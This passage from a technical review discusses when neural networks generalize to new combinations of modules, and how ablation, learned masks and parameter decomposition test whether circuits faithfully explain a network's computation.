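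Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has been trained on every module, but it can still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. To add two modules correctly, it must store them with their hidden neurons in the same order. The first two kinds of task force modules 1, 2 and 3 to share an order, and the other two do the same for 4, 5 and 6. Nothing makes the two orders match, so adding modules 1 and 6 may combine weights that belong to different neurons. Also training on tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 solves the problem, even though no training task combines 1 and 6.

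Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will handle every combination if three main conditions hold:

- every module appears in at least one training task;
- the training tasks connect all the modules, directly or through others;
- the student has no more modules or hidden neurons than the teacher.

The third condition prevents the student from using a separate module for each training task, which would fit the data without capturing what the tasks have in common. The proof also assumes unlimited examples of each task and some technical properties of the teacher. Under these conditions, the number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

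In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks did well on new combinations of modules when the training tasks met the first two conditions. They did poorly when each training task used only one module, because nothing then connected the modules. Students somewhat larger than the teacher learned better, but much larger ones generalized worse. Even successful students did worse when a task combined more modules than any task in training. Two monolithic methods, ANIL and MAML, failed on the new combinations. Hypernetworks also did better in two simulated worlds, one where an agent collects coloured objects and one where it pursues goals made of several parts.

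This is the best support for a version of the sufficiency claim, that correct modules generalize if the training tasks also show how the modules fit together. But Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that gradient descent will find the modular solution, even when it is the best one.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the reasoning of language models. A new prompt can combine familiar modules at an interface where they were never combined before, and each may then constrain the same intermediate choice. The paper proves that the modules can combine consistently if training included a choice that satisfies all of these constraints. In its experiments, training on withheld skills one at a time did not restore longer chains of reasoning, because the model also needed examples that combined the skills.

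### Large networks without built-in modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in modules, generalized to new combinations almost perfectly when they had enough training tasks and enough neurons. The tasks again came from a teacher that adds modules together, but each network also received a description of its current task. The failure of ANIL and MAML therefore does not show that a network needs a modular design.

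They also prove that a network of this kind can approximate the teacher using a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32. A network that memorized every combination would need almost nine times the capacity with 32 modules, while the general solution needs at most about twice as many neurons. This may be why larger networks didn't simply memorize, although the proof doesn't show that training will find the general solution.

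Leaving a module out of training or splitting the modules into unconnected groups still hurt generalization, as it had in hypernetworks. Networks did well when a few modules appeared much more often than the rest, but less well when a few appeared very rarely. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* likewise reports that vision models improved with more diverse combinations of concepts, not just with more data.

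These results are strong evidence that designers don't have to build modules in, but they don't show that a network can generalize without developing its own. Redhardt and colleagues mention the subnetworks in *Break It Down* as a possible explanation of how undivided networks succeed, but did not search their perceptrons for separate subnetworks.

Another difficulty is that a new test combination may give the same outputs as a training combination on many inputs. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of string functions such as sorting, keeping only the vowels ("filter") and returning the most frequent character ("mode"). Applied to "banana", filter then mode then sort gives "a", and so does mode then sort then filter. The two sequences agree on every string whose most frequent character is a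 vowel, so a network trained on one could often answer correctly on the other without combining anything.

Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of random strings, and varied how many test sequences belonged to the same group as a training sequence. Transformers trained only on final answers did better the more groups the training and test sets shared. When the sets shared no groups, the transformers' accuracy on new sequences fell almost to zero. This split is an especially demanding test because the low 1% threshold also removes training sequences that only slightly resemble the test ones.

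Transformers that also learned to write out the intermediate results were less reliable when functions appeared in different positions or next to different functions than in training, as were networks trained only on final answers. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, also became better at predicting the output of new programs when its additional training included programs equivalent to them.

This casts doubt on many reports that ordinary networks generalize, but less on the result of Redhardt and colleagues, whose definition requires different combinations to produce different functions. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Redhardt and colleagues combined modules by adding weights, so a new task may lie between several familiar ones, and a network might succeed by interpolating. In a sequence of string functions, by contrast, one wrong step usually makes everything after it wrong.

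### Whether modules accompany generalization

Schug and colleagues prove that a student hypernetwork the same size as its teacher can solve every task composed from the teacher's modules only if its own modules are linear combinations of them. The student's modules can therefore differ from the teacher's. If the teacher has modules A and B, the student could store A + B and A − B, then recover A by adding them and halving the result. Removing either stored module would affect both tasks that need A and tasks that need B, so the two functions would look entangled under ablation even though the student generalizes perfectly.

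Redhardt and colleagues used a different measure to study undivided networks. They trained a linear decoder to read from a hidden layer which modules a task used and how strongly. Across networks trained on different amounts of data, the decoder's accuracy explained at least 94% of the variation in generalization. Networks that failed to generalize lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input explicitly specified the modules. The relation also held, but less strongly, for four image generators composing scenes from text, where the decoder's accuracy explained between 49% and 76% of the variation in success.

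This supports the claim that an orderly representation of the parts accompanies generalization. It is much weaker evidence that the parts use separate weights, because a decoder can read two variables from the same neurons. Networks that generalize must also distinguish between tasks somehow, so some of the correlation is unsurprising.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) directly tests whether a network learns separate weights for separate functions. The network had to apply a different function to each of four input numbers, so the ideal network consists of four unconnected channels. Ordinary training and training with a penalty on squared weights both produced accurate networks that mixed the channels. Adding noise that grew with each neuron's activity produced four clear clusters.

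A mixed network can let the second input affect the first output along two routes that cancel. Noise makes the cancellation imperfect, so it is safer to keep the channels apart. If the noise has a constant size, however, the expected error depends only on the weights, and mixing costs nothing extra. Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that needs no noise, the sum of

w² × |h|^α

over all connections, where w is a connection's weight, h is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, and α is 1 or 2. With this penalty, the network separated the channels even when the task required mixing two of them at one stage, and it did the mixing in a single layer.

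Dropout also encouraged separate channels, because switching off a more active neuron causes a larger disturbance. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that dropout made image classifiers depend more on class-specific weights. Saturating activation functions such as tanh weakened the penalty's effect, which may be related to Saha and colleagues' difficulty in separating tanh networks neuron by neuron.

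The number of examples needed to find the channels grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the network had to learn from nearby examples that each output ignores all inputs but one. For example, if covering one input takes five points, covering two takes 25 and covering four takes 625. A network that already had the right channels could learn each function separately and avoid this growth.

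Networks that developed separate channels during training were more robust to noise. The evidence for generalization far beyond the training data comes from networks built with separate channels, so it supports the value of a correct design more than that of modules that emerge during training.

Do and colleagues started from a different kind of known solution, the evolved networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. When they kept the skull network's wiring but retrained most of its weights from random values, some of the orderly structure returned, such as neurons with symmetrical patterns. This suggested that the wiring matters, so they tried to find suitable wiring by pruning an ordinary network.

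In one case, removing neurons with similar activity reduced 5,477 weights to 343. The standard pruning methods left just as many weights, but their networks had a compositional score of zero, so the number of weights can't explain the difference in score. The score also improved with better optimizers.

They found the score's narrow peak in depth by comparing networks within three layers of a reference network. They propose predicting the best depth from how well the picture compresses, since a more complex picture may need more steps. But they evaluate the predictor with a margin of six layers either way, which is wider than the whole range in which they observed the peak, so it can narrow a search but can't reliably locate the peak.

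Each network draws only one picture, so there are no new combinations of parts to test it on. The study shows that depth and wiring affect a network's internal organization, but it can't show whether that organization helps the network generalize.

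## Stricter ablation and decomposition of the weights

The two-part test deletes weights completely and uses the loss of accuracy to infer what those weights did. This can mislead, because the deletion may disrupt the rest of the network, or other weights may take over the function of the deleted ones. Some researchers who split weights into components use a stricter kind of ablation, and they doubt that subnetworks found by masks would pass it.

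### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

Suppose a neuron's activity is 11 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9 when it is plural. The next layer subtracts 10, so it normally works with +1 or −1. In this invented network, several ablations have these effects on a sentence with a singular subject:

| Ablation | Neuron's activity | After subtracting 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | +1 |
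| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean over all sentences | 10 | 0 |
| Resampling from a plural sentence | 9 | −1 |
| Partial, keeping half | 5.5 | −4.5 |

Zero ablation removes the information about number, but it also produces a signal ten times as large as any that occurred in training, which may disturb unrelated functions. Mean ablation sets the neuron's activity to 10, which is a neutral signal but a value the neuron never actually has. Resampling copies the activity from another input, so the value is realistic but carries that input's information. Deleting a weight resembles zero ablation, because the next neuron loses both the usual level of the signal and its variations.

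*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case of this in a small language model. After "< u , v", the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Three parts of the last attention layer's output weights mattered for this prediction. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues think this part sets the typical size of the activations and does no sophisticated computing.

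The choice of ablation can therefore change the conclusion about a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation. They argue that the ablation partly determines what task a circuit has to perform. In the string-editing study, for example, averages could still carry information about which operation to perform, which zeros could not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in a pretrained language model.

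### Backups that hide a loss

Ablation can also do too little damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers remove part of a language model during factual recall, later parts can compensate. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had described similar "backup heads". It isn't clear why training produces them, since nobody removes parts of a model in normal use.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation in Pythia-1B on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of its training data. It compared each attention head's direct contribution to the output with how much resampling the head changed the output. If a head directly adds 2 points to a word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5 points. The model repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers, but only partly, so removing them still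 had a small effect.

Ranking parts by the damage their removal causes can put an important part near the bottom. When zero ablation disrupts the network generally, it can also make a part look more important than it is. A single accuracy score can't show how much each of these errors affected the result.

### Several circuits with perfect scores

Even a perfect score doesn't identify a circuit uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

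The same study found that several algorithms could pass interchange interventions perfectly, so swapping values doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses either. For example, a network can calculate "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and it may contain values that fit both descriptions. The study used toy networks. A larger task may rule out more of the alternatives, but researchers can't list them all to check.

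### Two terms that cancel

A simple sum shows why partial ablation is stricter than full ablation. Suppose a network computes x + 5x − 5x, with each term in a separate part. For x = 2, the output is 2. The table shows what happens when an ablation keeps only a fraction of the last two terms.

| Share of +5x kept | Share of −5x kept | Output for x = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
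| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | −8 |

If we keep a share p of +5x and a share q of −5x, the output is x × (1 + 5(p − q)), which is correct only when p equals q. When p and q are random values between 0 and 1, the output is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about twice x.

A mask that keeps only the first term reproduces the answer exactly, and a size penalty would favour it. This mask passes full ablation but fails partial ablation. Leaving out the two large terms wrongly implies that each is unimportant. Even if they always cancel, removing just one of them changes the answer drastically.

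### Splitting weights without naming subroutines

Bushnaq and colleagues built this stricter requirement into a method for dividing up a whole network without naming any subroutines in advance. Training splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, of the form UVᵀ. Each subcomponent's output points along U and is proportional to how strongly the input points in the direction V. Because a direction can mix many neurons, subcomponents may separate functions that a mask over individual weights can't.

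The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. Each input should need only a few of them, and fully or partly removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

To enforce this, a second network estimates the importance g of every subcomponent for each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

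m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A needed subcomponent always stays intact, while an unneeded one may keep any share of its strength. Some values of r are random. An adversary chooses others by gradient ascent, looking for the combination that changes the model's output most. In the example above, it would keep one of the cancelling terms and remove the other, so all three terms would have to count as needed.

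The approach grew out of attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each component in that method was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess how many would be active on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the smaller subcomponents and the random partial ablations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They tested the method on a network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. In the first weight matrix, it found one subcomponent for each function, even though the functions shared neurons.

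In the second matrix, the new method found a single block that served all the functions, whereas the older method had found about 100 separate parts. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the older result to a poor guess about the number of active components. A badly chosen setting can therefore make modules seem to exist in a decomposition too.

The 2026 study applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the word embeddings. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents in total, and an average of 205 at each position in a text. Making more subcomponents available hardly changed how many it used. Many had recognizable roles, and those in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. One pair in the second layer directed attention to recent words in several heads at once, so a mask over whole heads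 could not have isolated it.

However, the decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. The original model's average loss in predicting text was 2.71. This rose to 2.84 under random partial ablation and to 2.94 when only the needed subcomponents remained, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then compared an ordinary mask with one that had to withstand adversarial ablation. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for a small set of them that still predicted "her". The last three columns show the probability of "her" under different treatments of the subcomponents outside the set.

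| Search method | Set size | Others removed | Others kept at random | Others kept by an adversary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two plausible routes. One carries the princess's gender to the position of "lost", and the other uses the verb to make an object pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they can't suppress other routes through the model that favour different words, which the intact model has to do. A search using only random ablation found 14 subcomponents, which failed just as badly under adversarial ablation.

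The ordinary mask also gave "her" a higher probability than the whole model did. Bushnaq and colleagues often saw such masks score nearly 100% on a task that the full model did less well, much as the vowel circuits in speech networks had outperformed the full network. They warn that a masked model trained for a high score can easily reach a near-perfect one without the mask capturing more of the original computation.

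In their bracket example, removing the subcomponents that write the output of the second layer's attention lowered the whole model's probability for the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from a circuit run without the rest of the model, the probability stayed at about 1. Testing only the isolated circuit would have wrongly suggested that this attention layer was unnecessary.

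Bushnaq and colleagues argue from such results that learned masks like those of Csordás and colleagues are unlikely to be mechanistically faithful, that is, to reflect how the network computes its answer. Training optimizes these masks only for the case where everything outside them is removed, so partial ablation would probably break them. The masks also apply to a whole set of examples at once, and they can't divide an individual weight between functions. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write more mildly that the finding "casts some doubt" on most methods of identifying subnetworks.

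This is an argument by analogy, since they didn't test the masks they criticize. Their six-part mask had to predict only one word in one sentence. A mask for addition or insideness has to work on thousands of examples, so it is less likely to work by coincidence. Still, ordinary mask training doesn't penalize a mask that works only when everything else is removed.

### How much strictness is reasonable

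An adversary free to choose any ablation would reject sound explanations too. Suppose 1,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down. Their effects cancel, but removing only the 500 that lower the output raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate their decomposition with the same ablation on a whole batch of texts, so that the adversary has to find systematic faults rather than exploit noise in a single text.

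Even so, their decomposition withstands only a limited adversarial search. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They don't know how much robustness an explanation needs. Failure is therefore a matter of degree, and a fair comparison would give masks and decompositions the same number of steps.

Decomposition doesn't solve the problem of non-uniqueness either. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) note in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that full decompositions from different random seeds matched only moderately. The average cosine similarity of the best-matching subcomponents was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for those they read, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this variation is harmless, because different sets of subcomponents can add up to the same larger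 mechanism.

Decomposition can also miss backups. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number while randomly switching off one of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to copy. Their decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts. They detected this by removing a part from the isolated circuit and then removing the same part from the whole model. If performance drops only in the isolated circuit, the whole model probably contains a backup. The same check would work for a circuit found with a mask.

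### The case for masks

Masks have a practical advantage when a researcher already has a hypothesis. Decomposition separates subcomponents mainly by which inputs require them, so it is unlikely to separate two functions that every input requires. Most pictures in the inside-and-touching task may require both subroutines, so a decomposition could treat them as one mechanism. A researcher who trains a mask can supply examples in which only insideness determines the answer. A reader of the post raised a related doubt, that decomposition relies on parts that matter for only a few words, while the most important circuits may be useful for many.

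Masks also have fewer numbers to train, only one for each weight in the language model under study. According to its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed for decomposition by studying only chosen inputs and leaving the rest of the weights undivided, as a single remainder. For CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They found 1,638 subcomponents, many of which the model also used for other kinds of text. Removing individual subcomponents specific to CSS made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left them unchanged on other languages.

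They came closer to a double dissociation in a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some subcomponents mattered for only one completion. Removing them could suppress either completion with almost no change to the model's behaviour on other text. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model give each completion in place of the other. These completions are memorized associations, not subroutines of a rule, but a similar experiment could target insideness and contact.

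When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the decomposition only on the chosen inputs, it still reproduced the right answers, but removing its subcomponents badly disrupted other text. Weight masks have less room to fail this way because they can't change a weight's value. Including examples of the other subroutine in mask training might still reduce unwanted damage to it.

Controls such as untrained networks and random removals can strengthen a mask study without a full decomposition, but random removals alone can't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani found that removing circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks hurt language models more than removing random sets of the same size, even though the circuits were not specific to their tasks. The two-part test addresses specificity directly by comparing the masks for two subroutines. It can also work when a mask misses some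 of what the network uses. If removing an incomplete insideness subnetwork harms insideness but not contact, the removed weights still matter more for insideness.

No one appears to have published adversarial tests of the subnetworks from these compositional tasks. A fair test of an insideness subnetwork would use the examples from the target test, where contact doesn't vary. If contact did vary, restoring some of the contact weights should change the subnetwork's answers, because the full network responds to contact. On the target test's examples, the subnetwork should keep choosing the right picture whatever share of the other weights the researchers restore, using the same shares for a whole batch of pictures. They could also remove varying shares of the insideness weights from the full network and check whether it still performs well on contact each time.
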